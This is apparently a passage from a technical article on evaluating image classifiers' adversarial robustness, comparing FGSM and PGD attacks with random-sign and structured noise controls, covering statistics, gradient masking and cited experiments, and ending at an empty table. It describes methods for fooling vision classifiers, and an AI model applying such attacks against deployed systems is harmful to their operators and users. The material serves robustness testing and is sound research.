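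They also apply their attacks after resizing and cropping. Shrinking an image after adding random signs would weaken the perturbation, because averaging a 2 × 2 block of independent signs halves their typical size.

If ε is a whole number of brightness levels and the original image has 8 bits, a random sign perturbation gives another valid 8-bit image, and rounding changes nothing. PGD can leave values between levels, so rounding can alter its perturbation. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note that rounding to 8 bits can sometimes defeat attacks that look for the smallest possible change. An ε of 0.1 causes trouble for both perturbations because it equals 25.5 levels, and rounding up to 26 would exceed the limit. The competition's organisers moved every attack's output back inside the limit instead of relying on the entrants' code.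 Doing the same to the final images is useful here.

### Batch statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using their mean and variance. These layers compute both from the current batch of images during training and use stored averages in evaluation mode.

If a model with batch normalisation stays in training mode, its prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Noise added to the whole batch changes the batch statistics, and normalising with them removes part of the noise's effect. In common implementations, the stored averages also change with every batch, so the model tested under the last condition differs slightly from the one tested under the first. The rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* excluded such behaviour by requiring classifiers to be deterministic, to keep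 no state and to process one image at a time. One can check for it quickly by classifying an image alone and again within a batch. The scores should agree apart from tiny numerical differences.

### Matching the realised size

The nominal budget is the ε in the settings file, and the realised size is the norm of the actual change to the model's input. The two can differ widely. Ismalej and colleagues compared FGSM with an attack that divides the gradient by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε, so that only the pixel with the largest gradient entry changes by the full ε. Both attacks had a nominal budget of 8/255, but the second one's average L2 norm was 0.16, about a quarter of FGSM's. An undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the other attack. Ismalej and colleagues suggest that future work could match budgets by the size of the change actually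 applied.

Shirian and colleagues did this for the L1 norm. They wanted to know whether capping the change to any one pixel forces an attack to spread its changes over more pixels. An attack with a cap might simply use less of its budget, which would also make its changes look smaller. For each image that the capped attack fooled, they therefore

- recorded the L1 norm of the finished perturbation,
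- reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that number as its budget, and
- required the two norms to agree within 0.25%.

The typical mismatch between the totals was below one part in a million, so a smaller total could not explain why the median largest change on CIFAR-10 was 0.063 with the cap and 0.306 without it.

The same idea works for random signs, with the L2 norm in place of L1. Save the attack's realised L2 norm for each image, then rescale the random signs until they have that norm after clipping. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact way to find the scale. For a pattern of signs, the scale η must satisfy

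Σᵢ min(η², rᵢ²) = t²

where t is the target norm and rᵢ is the distance that pixel i can move in its chosen direction before it reaches the end of the brightness range. Each pixel contributes η² until it runs out of room and a constant amount after that. The sum is therefore a series of straight lines when plotted against η², and sorting the rᵢ is enough to find the line that contains the answer.

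Matching the L2 norm can require an η above the L-infinity limit of ε. In the example with 80% black pixels, restoring the nominal norm of 28ε would require η = 1.29ε. Matching Ismalej and colleagues' realised FGSM norm of 0.67 would require about 0.98ε, which is within the limit. A sensible rule is to rescale when the required η is at most ε, and otherwise to keep η = ε and report both norms.

The random sign baseline should include the images on which the attack failed, unlike Shirian and colleagues' control. If only the images on which the attack succeeded were kept, accuracy under the attack would be zero by construction.

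### Noise attacks in public code

Public code libraries include several random noise attacks, but their defaults do not give this baseline. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, offers uniform noise with a fixed L-infinity size and uniform or Gaussian noise with a fixed L2 size, but it lists no stand-alone random sign attack. Some of the L2 versions use Rauber and Bethge's method to correct for clipping. Uniform noise between −ε and +ε has an L2 norm about 58% as large as FGSM's, so it is a weaker control at the same ε.

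The Noise attack in CleverHans, another attack library, also draws its noise from a uniform distribution. Its default ε is 0.3, and it clips only if the user supplies both ends of the valid range. On images with pixel values from 0 to 255, a change of 0.3 would be less than a third of one brightness level.

Random signs appear in code for the FGSM variant that starts with a random step. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.rand_fgsm_attack*, uses `torch.randn_like(input).sign()` to draw an independent random sign for each value in the batch. The same line can generate the perturbation for the baseline. MindArmour, a library with similar single-step attacks, sets ε to 7% of the data range and omits the random step by default.

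Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.blended_noise* searches for noise that fools the model instead of measuring accuracy at a fixed noise size. It blends the image with uniform noise at up to 10,000 strengths and 1,000 random patterns, and by default it stops at the first error.

### Average accuracy and accuracy over K draws

Drawing K random perturbations per image gives two accuracies to report. The first is the average over all draws, which measures the effect of a typical random perturbation. The second counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every draw, which treats the random signs as a crude attack with K attempts.

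If a single draw causes an error with probability p, at least one of K draws does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose that each of 1,000 images has a probability p of 5% of being misclassified in any one draw. Average accuracy is then 95%, and the lowest accuracy among 20 draws would be about 94%. But only 36% of the images would be classified correctly in all 20 draws. The lowest accuracy of any seed is therefore not a substitute for checking each image across the seeds.

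K needs to be reported because the second accuracy can only fall as K grows. Foolbox's repeated noise attacks use 100 draws by default. In the flat-boundary example with ε = 8/255, the label of an image 0.05 from the boundary changed in 5.5% of draws, so the chance of at least one change in 100 draws is 99.7%. For an image 0.10 away, the chance rises from 0.07% with one draw to about 7% with 100. By default, these attacks check whether the model already misclassifies the clean image, so a test on the full test set should report clean errors separately.

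Attacks also benefit from extra attempts. Shirian and colleagues ran one L1 attack five times on 700 ImageNet images and kept the highest-loss result for each image. The success rate rose from 88.7% after one run to 92.4% after five. If an attack has several restarts, the control should have at least as many draws. For a fairer comparison, the control's accuracy should count an image as wrong if any draw causes an error.

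A defence's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy under the strongest attack. The winning defence in the 2017 competition classified 95.3% of images correctly on average over all the attacks, but only 11.8% under the attack that worked best against it. The average also combined results for four values of ε, from 4/255 to 16/255, so it could not show how accuracy changed with perturbation size.

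### Loss and margin

Accuracy changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary, but the margin and the loss can change even when it doesn't. If random signs leave accuracy at 100%, the average change in margin still shows whether they had almost no effect or brought many images close to an error.

These averages need not be zero, even for a linear classifier without clipping. With more than two classes, noise can change which wrong class has the highest score, which slightly lowers the average margin. Cross-entropy curves upwards, so its average tends to rise. Reporting the spread over draws along with the mean is therefore useful. Margins also depend on the scale of a model's scores, which differs between models, so dividing by the average clean margin makes models easier to compare.

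### Paired comparisons and uncertainty

Because both perturbations use the same images, the analysis can compare them image by image. Shirian and colleagues did this for the five-run attack with and without a cap. Both versions fooled the network on 643 images and both failed on 35. The capped version alone succeeded on 18, and the uncapped version alone on 4. Only the last two groups help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of these 22 images would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.0043. This calculation, called McNemar's test, applies directly when comparing one random draw with one attack.

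With several draws per image, each image's difference is the share of draws that the model classified correctly, minus 1 if it also classified the attacked image correctly or minus 0 if it did not. The gap is the average of these differences. A bootstrap gives its confidence interval by repeatedly choosing images at random with replacement and recomputing the gap. Shirian and colleagues used 2,000 repetitions for their paired differences. The bootstrap should resample images, not single draws, because 20 draws on each of 1,000 images are not equivalent to 20,000 separate images.

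The precision of the measured accuracy depends mostly on the number of images. Kurakin and colleagues used 50,000, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 percentage points for an accuracy near 40%. With 1,000 images, it would be ±3 points. The usual formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width at 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval, which Shirian and colleagues use for success rates, avoids this and runs from 0% to 0.38% if none of 1,000 images fails.

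If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the true failure rate p is about 3/n. This comes from setting the probability of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p. For example, 100 draws on one image without an error show only that its failure rate is probably below 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 draws without an error.

When a test uses several random draws for each of many images, the safe value of n for the average failure rate is the number of images. A few vulnerable images might fail in every draw, and more draws on the other images would not reveal them.

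### A completed example

All the numbers in the table below are invented. They are for an undefended network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that it classifies correctly, with 20 random draws per image and one run of PGD. The average clean margin is 9.4. The gap is calculated from the average accuracy over draws, and its 95% interval comes from resampling images.

At ε = 8/255, 2,320 of the 20,000 random draws cause errors, spread across 290 images. PGD causes an error on every image at the same ε. The 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the share of similar images that the model would still classify correctly under this attack. The random perturbations are slightly longer than PGD's at every ε because PGD does not move every pixel to the limit.

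| ε (invented data) | Realised L2 norm, random / PGD | Random signs: average accuracy | Random signs: correct in all 20 draws | Accuracy under PGD | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Average change in margin, random / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 1/255 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 41.2% | 58.4 (55.4 to 61.4) | −0.02 / −8.6 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 / 0.40 | 98.9% | 96.9% | 7.9% | 91.0 (89.3 to 92.7) | −0.06 / −17 |
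| 4/255 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 0.3% | 96.5 (95.6 to 97.4) | −0.25 / −31 |
| 8/255 | 1.70 / 1.55 | 88.4% | 71.0% | 0.0% | 88.4 (87.0 to 89.8) | −1.0 / −48 |

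## Which other controls keep more of the attack's structure?

Random signs have the same size as an FGSM perturbation but none of its other properties. FGSM's signs form patterns that are specific to one image, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. A control that keeps some of these properties can test whether they account for part of the damage. Most ordinary noise is a looser control than random signs because it doesn't match the attack's size.

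### Uniform and Gaussian noise

The table compares five kinds of noise before clipping. The last column uses the earlier flat-boundary example for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and gives the chance that one draw flips the label of an image 0.05 from the boundary. For comparison, FGSM always flips the label in this example.

| Noise | Largest change to one value | L2 norm, relative to FGSM's | Chance of flipping the label |
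|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | ε | 100% | 5.5% |
| Uniform between −ε and ε | Just under ε | 58% | 0.3% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ε | About 3.7ε | 100% | 5.5% |
| The same Gaussian, with larger changes cut back to ±ε | ε | 72% | 1.3% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation ε/2, truncated at ±ε | Just under ε | 44% | 0.015% |

Uniform noise typically shifts the score 58% as much as random signs do, but the chance of an error falls by much more, from 5.5% to 0.3%. Testing with uniform noise instead of random signs would therefore widen the gap between the noise and the attack, but only because the noise is smaller. The truncated noise in the last row, which Kurakin and colleagues also tried, is even weaker.

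Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε causes as many errors as random signs in this example, but it breaks the L-infinity limit. It is a more natural control for an attack with an L2 limit, which does not cap each value separately.

### Patterns across the image

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how smooth gradients are. They divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles and replaced the entries in each tile with their average. The averaged gradients pointed in fairly similar directions to the originals, even when the tiles were large. Independent random signs have no such smoothness, so averaging them over a tile removes most of the pattern.

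Suppose a CIFAR-10 network's gradient is constant within each 4 × 4 block of a colour channel, and a control uses one coin flip per block instead of one per value. The 16 changes in a block then push the score in the same direction instead of partly cancelling, so the typical shift in the score is four times as large, though both norms stay the same. For an image 0.10 from the boundary, the chance of a flipped label rises from 0.07% to 21%.

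The gain from 4 × 4 blocks is at most a factor of four, and it is smaller for real gradients because they vary within a block. If the gradient alternated between equal positive and negative entries, the block pattern would have no effect.

#### Waves

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, studied perturbations shaped like regular waves, called Fourier basis functions. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a wave that enters it comes out stronger or weaker but with the same frequency. They proved that in a stack of these layers, with wrap-around edges and no nonlinear units or downsampling, the input pattern that the layers amplify most can be a wave of a single frequency.

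Real networks don't meet those conditions, so the researchers tested the idea on trained ones. They applied the same wave to every ImageNet image for all four networks and counted how many predictions changed. With a limit of 10/255, the wave changed 35% to 50% of predictions, depending on the network. Replacing each value of the wave with +ε or −ε, according to its sign, raised this to between 40% and 53%. Random noise within the same limit changed only 8% to 12%.

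The signed wave has the same L2 norm as FGSM, but the random noise was probably smaller. If Tsuzuku and Sato drew the noise uniformly within the limit, its L2 norm was only 58% of the signed wave's. Their results at 20/255 help correct for this, because uniform noise at that limit has an L2 norm about 15% larger than the signed wave's at 10/255. The noise at 20/255 still changed only 15% to 20% of predictions, so size doesn't explain the difference in effect.

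The wave had another advantage because Tsuzuku and Sato tried every frequency on a batch of images and chose the one with the highest average success. They did no such search for the noise. The chosen wave is therefore a weak attack rather than a blind control. A fairer control would draw the frequency at random and report the average success over many draws.

The sensitivity also varies between networks. On CIFAR-10, a wave chosen separately for each network changed between 51% and 82% of predictions, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise. On MNIST, the best wave changed fewer than 1% of predictions in three of the four convolutional networks. Networks without convolutional layers mostly had no especially sensitive frequencies on any of the small datasets, which supports the explanation based on convolution. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari,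 Ng and Foo, 2023) applied a Fourier transform to input gradients and also found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. No single wave can therefore serve as a standard control for every model.

Tsuzuku and Sato also found that FGSM's perturbations are concentrated almost entirely in each network's sensitive frequencies, which were not always the highest. Independent random signs spread their strength evenly over all frequencies on average, so only a small part of it reaches the sensitive ones. Some of the gap between FGSM and random signs could therefore come from the kind of pattern FGSM adds, rather than from how well that pattern fits a particular image.

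#### Stripes and squares

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides better evidence about patterns chosen blindly. It is a black-box attack that uses the model's scores but not its gradients. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each stripe and colour channel. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses one random sign per channel for the whole square, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

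Andriushchenko and colleagues varied these choices on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and ε = 0.05. Every version eventually fooled the network on every image it had classified correctly, but the versions differed widely in how many times they had to query the model for its scores.

| Values changed at each step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
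| Scattered | Independent | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One per channel | Uniformly random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Switching from scattered values with independent signs to squares with shared signs cut the average by more than 80%. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain this advantage with the same argument as the block calculation above. If the gradient keeps one sign within a square, the effect of a shared sign grows with the gradient's L1 norm, as FGSM's does, while the effect of independent signs grows only with its L2 norm.

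The striped start can serve as a control because it doesn't use the model's scores, whereas the full search uses them to decide which changes to keep. The stripes also match FGSM in both norms, apart from clipping. On VGG-16-BN, another ImageNet network, the median number of queries was 1, so a single random set of stripes was enough to fool the network on at least half of the images. The median was 24 on Inception v3, so not every network is this sensitive to stripes.

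Tsuzuku and Sato tested less regular noise on a similar network, their own VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Random noise at 20/255 changed 19.7% of its predictions. If that noise was uniform, its root-mean-square change was 0.045, close to the stripes' 0.05. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used separately trained networks, but it suggests that the stripes' regular pattern causes much of the damage.

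A random striped pattern for a colour image 224 pixels wide needs 672 coin flips, while independent signs need 150,528. Two blind patterns with the same ε and L2 norm can cause very different numbers of errors, so "random perturbation" is too vague a description of a control, and a paper should state how it drew the signs.

### Rearranging the attack's own pattern

Instead of designing a new pattern, a tester can take the attack's perturbation and destroy one property at a time.

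| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | FGSM's L-infinity and L2 norms | All other structure |
| Shuffled attack | Every value of the perturbation, and so its norms and average change | The positions of the values |
| Flipped or rotated attack | Every value and the smoothness of the pattern | The pattern's alignment with the image |
| Attack on another image | The features that attacks on this model share | The fit to this particular image |
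| Noise with a matched spectrum | The L2 norm and the strength of each frequency | The positions of edges and shapes in the pattern |

#### Shuffling

Shuffling moves a perturbation's values to random positions. PGD leaves some values between −ε and +ε, so a shuffled copy of a PGD perturbation matches its size more closely than random signs do. Shuffling within each colour channel also preserves any overall tint.

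A shuffled copy of FGSM's signs differs from random signs mainly in the average change in brightness. FGSM need not raise and lower equal numbers of values, and shuffling preserves the imbalance. Suppose that 60% of the signs are positive because a linear classifier's weights follow a bell curve centred slightly off zero. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, the shuffled copy would shift the classifier's score by an average of only about 6% as much as FGSM, but this equals 2.7 standard deviations of the shift from random signs. A shuffled attack could therefore cause noticeably more errors than random signs, and the difference would show how much an overall change in brightness or colour contributes.

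#### Flipping and rotating

One control flips the perturbation vertically before adding it to the unflipped image. Neighbouring values remain neighbours, so the flipped pattern is just as smooth as the original, but it no longer lines up with the objects in the image. The flip also mirrors diagonal waves, so those that leaned left now lean right. Rotating the pattern by 180 degrees avoids this and preserves the strength of every frequency exactly.

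Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used vertically flipped perturbations as a control in an experiment with 38 people, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random masks, then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers computed the perturbations on ten ImageNet networks at once, with ε = 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. They first narrowed the images' brightness range so that the perturbations would not need clipping.

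People might make more mistakes on adversarial images just because a visible perturbation makes a picture harder to see. A flipped perturbation should degrade the picture about as much, so comparing mistakes under the original and flipped perturbations can separate this effect from any effect of the pattern's direction.

Elsayed and colleagues first checked the control on two networks that they had not used to compute the perturbations. The original perturbations made these networks choose the intended wrong class on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the network and the type of image, compared with at most 1.5% for the flipped ones. Accuracy is a better comparison because it also counts other mistakes. It was 6% to 17% with the original perturbations and 85% to 95% with the flipped ones. The researchers had kept only perturbations that fooled all ten networks used to compute them, so these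 results are for unusually strong attacks.

The effect on people was much smaller but went in the same direction. Each participant could see up to three groups of images: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. In 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and group, accuracy was lower with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

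Flipped patterns are a strict control because they match the attack in many ways, but they can fail on symmetric images. If an object looks nearly the same upside down, the gradient might too, and the flipped pattern would keep part of the attack. A left-right flip is riskier than a vertical one because many animals and objects are roughly symmetric from side to side. Comparing each perturbation's signs with those of its flipped copy would reveal the problem. About half the signs should agree if the two patterns are unrelated and have equal numbers of both signs.

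#### Using the attack on another image

A swapped control adds the perturbation computed for one image to a different image. It keeps whatever the attacks on a model have in common, including the frequencies to which the model is sensitive, but removes the fit to the particular image.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this control wouldn't weaken the attack if both images belonged to the same class. The gradient has the same direction for every image in a class, so the two FGSM perturbations would be identical. A perturbation from the other class would have the opposite signs and would move the image away from the boundary. A report of a swapped control should therefore give the classes of both images, because an average over all pairs could hide two large and opposite effects.

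In deep networks, too, a single direction can change the answer on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) searched for a pattern that would do this on as many images as possible. For two ImageNet networks, CaffeNet and VGG-F, the pattern worked on more than 90% of the 50,000 validation images. The search used 10,000 training images, so a perturbation computed for just one image should usually transfer less well. But a swapped control may still cause errors. If it causes many, the model has weaknesses shared across inputs, and the perturbation's size alone is probably not the cause.

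#### Matching the spectrum

A Fourier transform describes a pattern as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). To build noise with the attack's spectrum, a tester keeps the amplitudes, adds random shifts to the phases and transforms the result back. Using the same shifts for all three colour channels also keeps the relation between the colours. The new pattern has the same L2 norm as the attack and the same strength at each frequency, but its edges and shapes are in different places.

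This noise no longer stays within the L-infinity limit. The sum of many waves with random phases tends to follow a bell curve, so about a third of the values exceed ε in magnitude if the original was an FGSM perturbation. Replacing each value with +ε or −ε, according to its sign, restores both norms but weakens the pattern. For example, if neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.5, their signs would have a correlation of only about 0.33. Rotating the original perturbation by 180 degrees keeps the amplitudes, both norms and the correlations between neighbours, but it provides only one control per image instead of many random draws.

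*Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) gives some indirect evidence that phases matter. It compared images that had only the amplitudes of an adversarial image with images that had only its phases. The images with its phases were better at fooling classifiers trained on clean images, but less effective than the full adversarial image. The amplitudes and phases came from whole images, in which the photograph is much stronger than the perturbation, so the result doesn't show how noise matched to the perturbation alone would perform.

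### Keeping some of the gradient's signs

All of these controls compare the attack with a pattern that lacks some property. A graded control instead moves in steps from random signs to FGSM. With probability p, each value gets the sign that FGSM would choose, and otherwise it gets the opposite sign. Both norms stay fixed, and only the share of signs that match FGSM's changes.

FGSM lowers a linear classifier's score difference by ε‖w‖₁. In the graded control, each value contributes its part of that drop when its sign is correct and an equal rise when it is wrong. The average drop is therefore

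p · ε‖w‖₁ − (1 − p) · ε‖w‖₁ = (2p − 1) ε‖w‖₁

When half the signs are correct (p = 0.5), the average drop is zero, as it is for random signs. At p = 0.55 it is a tenth of FGSM's, and at p = 1 it equals FGSM's.

In the CIFAR-10 example, FGSM's drop is about 44 times the standard deviation of the shift from random signs, so even a tenth of that drop is about 4.4 standard deviations. The next table applies this to an image 0.10 from the boundary at ε = 8/255.

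| Probability that a sign is correct | Average drop, as a share of FGSM's | Average drop, in standard deviations of a random draw | Chance of flipping the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.07% |
| 51% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 52% | 4% | 1.8 | 8% |
| 55% | 10% | 4.4 | 89% |
| 60% | 20% | 8.8 | Practically 100% |

A random perturbation rarely gets this many signs right by chance. In about 95% of draws, between 48.2% and 51.8% of the 3,072 signs agree with the gradient. A small advantage has an even larger effect on larger images. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, 55% correct signs would give an average drop of about 31 standard deviations.

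#### Experiments with partly correct signs

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test to find out how accurately a black-box attacker must estimate the gradient. They gave FGSM the correct signs for a chosen share k of the input values and random signs for the rest. Half of the random signs are correct by chance, so the total share of correct signs is p = (1 + k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1. If the attacker chooses at random which values get the correct signs, k is also the share of FGSM's average drop that remains.

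In a test on 1,000 random ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, perturbations with the correct sign for a random 20% of the values made the network misclassify more than 60% of the images. Because some of the remaining signs were correct by chance, about 60% of all the signs were correct. If the count of misclassified images included those the network already got wrong without a perturbation, the attack caused somewhat fewer errors than this.

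Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's extension to three datasets avoids that uncertainty because it counts only images that the networks had classified correctly. Of 1,000 images per dataset, this left 987 for MNIST, 962 for CIFAR-10 and 792 for ImageNet. They plotted the misclassification rate against k in two ways, choosing which values got the correct sign either at random or by the size of their gradient entries. Their rate of about 70% at k = 30% came from the second method.

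The second method should be stronger, because large gradient entries account for more of FGSM's drop. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 30% make up 58% of the gradient's L1 norm. Correct signs on those entries would keep 58% of FGSM's average drop, compared with 30% for entries chosen at random.

These rates also depend on ε. For a linear classifier, using the correct signs on a random share k of the values at ε has the same effect, on average, as full FGSM at kε. The 20% in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is therefore roughly equivalent to FGSM at ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels. An undefended ImageNet network often fails at that size, which makes the result less surprising. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also used 0.05 for ImageNet, but 12/255 (about 0.047) for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. When they switched to an L2 limit, the misclassification rates on MNIST and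 CIFAR-10 fell substantially. On MNIST, that limit allowed a change of only about 0.1 per pixel when spread equally over the image.

The graded control can also put the other controls on a common scale. The average fall in margin under a control, divided by the fall under FGSM, corresponds to a value of k. For example, if a flipped perturbation lowered the margin 4% as much as FGSM did, its effect would match that of a pattern with 52% correct signs.

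## What does each possible result of the comparison mean?

The comparison can come out in four ways at any one ε.

| Result at one ε | What it usually means | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attack lowers accuracy | The direction of the perturbation matters | Controls that keep more of the attack's structure, and a stronger attack |
| Both lower accuracy | The model is fragile to noise, or ε is too large | Smaller ε, and a check that people still recognise the noisy images |
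| Neither lowers accuracy | The model may be robust, or the attack may have failed | Larger ε, a different loss, gradient-free attacks and attacks computed on other models |
| Random signs lower accuracy more than the attack does | The attack is broken or unsuited to the model | Repairs to the attack, then the whole comparison again |

The same model can give different results at different ε. An undefended network may withstand both random and adversarial perturbations when ε is tiny, fail only under adversarial ones when ε is moderate, and fail under both when ε is large.

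### Only the attack lowers accuracy

The two perturbations have the same size, so the extra damage must depend on which way each value moved. The comparison doesn't show which property of the pattern caused it, but stripes, flipped attacks and the other structured controls can narrow that down. What the gap implies about the features a model has learned is a separate question.

This result also doesn't prove that the attack works properly, because a faulty attack can still do much more damage than noise. Carlini (2019) gives an example in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, an unfinished draft. The developers of DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, reported that FGSM at ε = 0.3 made an MNIST network misclassify 30.4% of images. On the same network, Carlini got 38.3% with their code and 61% with the FGSM code in CleverHans.

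Random signs would probably not have revealed this fault. Gaussian noise of the same root-mean-square size caused error rates of only about 5% in Szegedy and colleagues' small MNIST networks, far below even the faulty attack's 30.4%. A second implementation of the attack is a better check. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also suggests doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the success rate rises, which would mean the original number was too small.

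### Both lower accuracy

If people can still recognise the noisy images but the model cannot, the model is fragile to noise and would fail even without an adversary. If people cannot recognise them either, ε is too large for the errors to be good evidence of fragility. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for testing CIFAR-10 at 0.1 and 0.2, roughly three and six times the usual limit.

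No classifier can be robust at ε = 0.5, because an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time. If accuracy under attack is higher than that, the attack has failed.

Random signs at ε = 0.5 leave some information about the original image. A pixel value of 0.8 becomes 1 or 0.3, and a value of 0.2 becomes 0.7 or 0. At ε = 1, clipping sets every value to 0 or 1 depending only on its random sign, so no information about the image remains. Average accuracy under random signs must then equal chance on a test set with equal numbers from each class.

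The gap is also harder to interpret when both perturbations greatly reduce accuracy. Accuracy under attack cannot fall below zero, so once it gets there, any further loss under random signs narrows the gap. In the invented CIFAR-10 example, the gap shrank for this reason from 96.5 points at 4/255 to 88.4 points at 8/255, although the attack had not become any less dependent on direction. Results at smaller ε are more useful in such cases.

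### Neither lowers accuracy

Accuracy under random signs is usually high whether the model is robust or the attack failed, so it can't distinguish the two cases. The undefended network in the invented example scored 98.9% under random signs at 2/255, and a robust network would also score close to 100%. Testing more random draws helps little unless random failures are fairly common. Telling the two cases apart requires an attack that would have succeeded if the model were fragile.

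#### Gradient masking

A frequent cause of failed attacks is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial perturbations still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes this happen. They describe three ways in which it can:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for instance because the defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image.
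- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use after passing through a very long computation.

The remedy depends on what makes the gradient unreliable. If a preprocessing step has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the step normally but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged, or uses a smooth approximation of the step. If the defence is randomised, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If the defence relies on a long computation, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid that computation.

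Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, showed no obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at ε = 0.031. Standard attacks had also failed to break the seven defences, so a failed attack alone was poor evidence of robustness.

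Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's gradients, does better than a white-box attack, which does.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some images.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.

#### Vanishing gradients in ballot readers

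Masking can also occur in a model with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They attacked each network on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

The attack on one type of network, ResNet-20, often had no gradient to follow. In one example, the network's two final scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The gap was so wide that 32-bit arithmetic rounded the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, which made the cross-entropy gradient zero.

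The researchers then replaced cross-entropy with the margin, which for two classes is the difference between the two scores. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under both versions of the attack. One copy of the network had trained only on clearly filled or blank bubbles, and the other had also trained on ambiguous marks.

| Training images | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
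|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The network trained on clear bubbles seemed perfectly robust even at 255/255, where an attacker could replace a blank bubble with a filled one. For the other network, accuracy rose with ε, which is another warning sign. But masking doesn't always hide a weakness at small ε. The better attack still caused no errors at 8/255 in the network trained on clear bubbles.

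Mahmood and colleagues concentrated on white-box attacks, and the body of their paper describes no random or gradient-free check. They recognised the masking from the zero gradients and the odd accuracy curves, and the new loss confirmed it. Random signs at 255/255 would also have exposed the problem. This perturbation would have replaced every image with random binary noise, on which any classifier averages 50% accuracy when half the bubbles are marked. A score of 50% under random signs and 100% under attack would have been clear evidence of a broken attack. At 8/255, random signs might well not have revealed the problem.

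#### Robustness under only one norm

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training of image classifiers with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning setup, the classifier picks a label at random according to its own probabilities and earns a reward if the label is correct. The researchers trained the same six-layer network on CIFAR-10 in both ways and attacked both versions with several methods.

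| Attack | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
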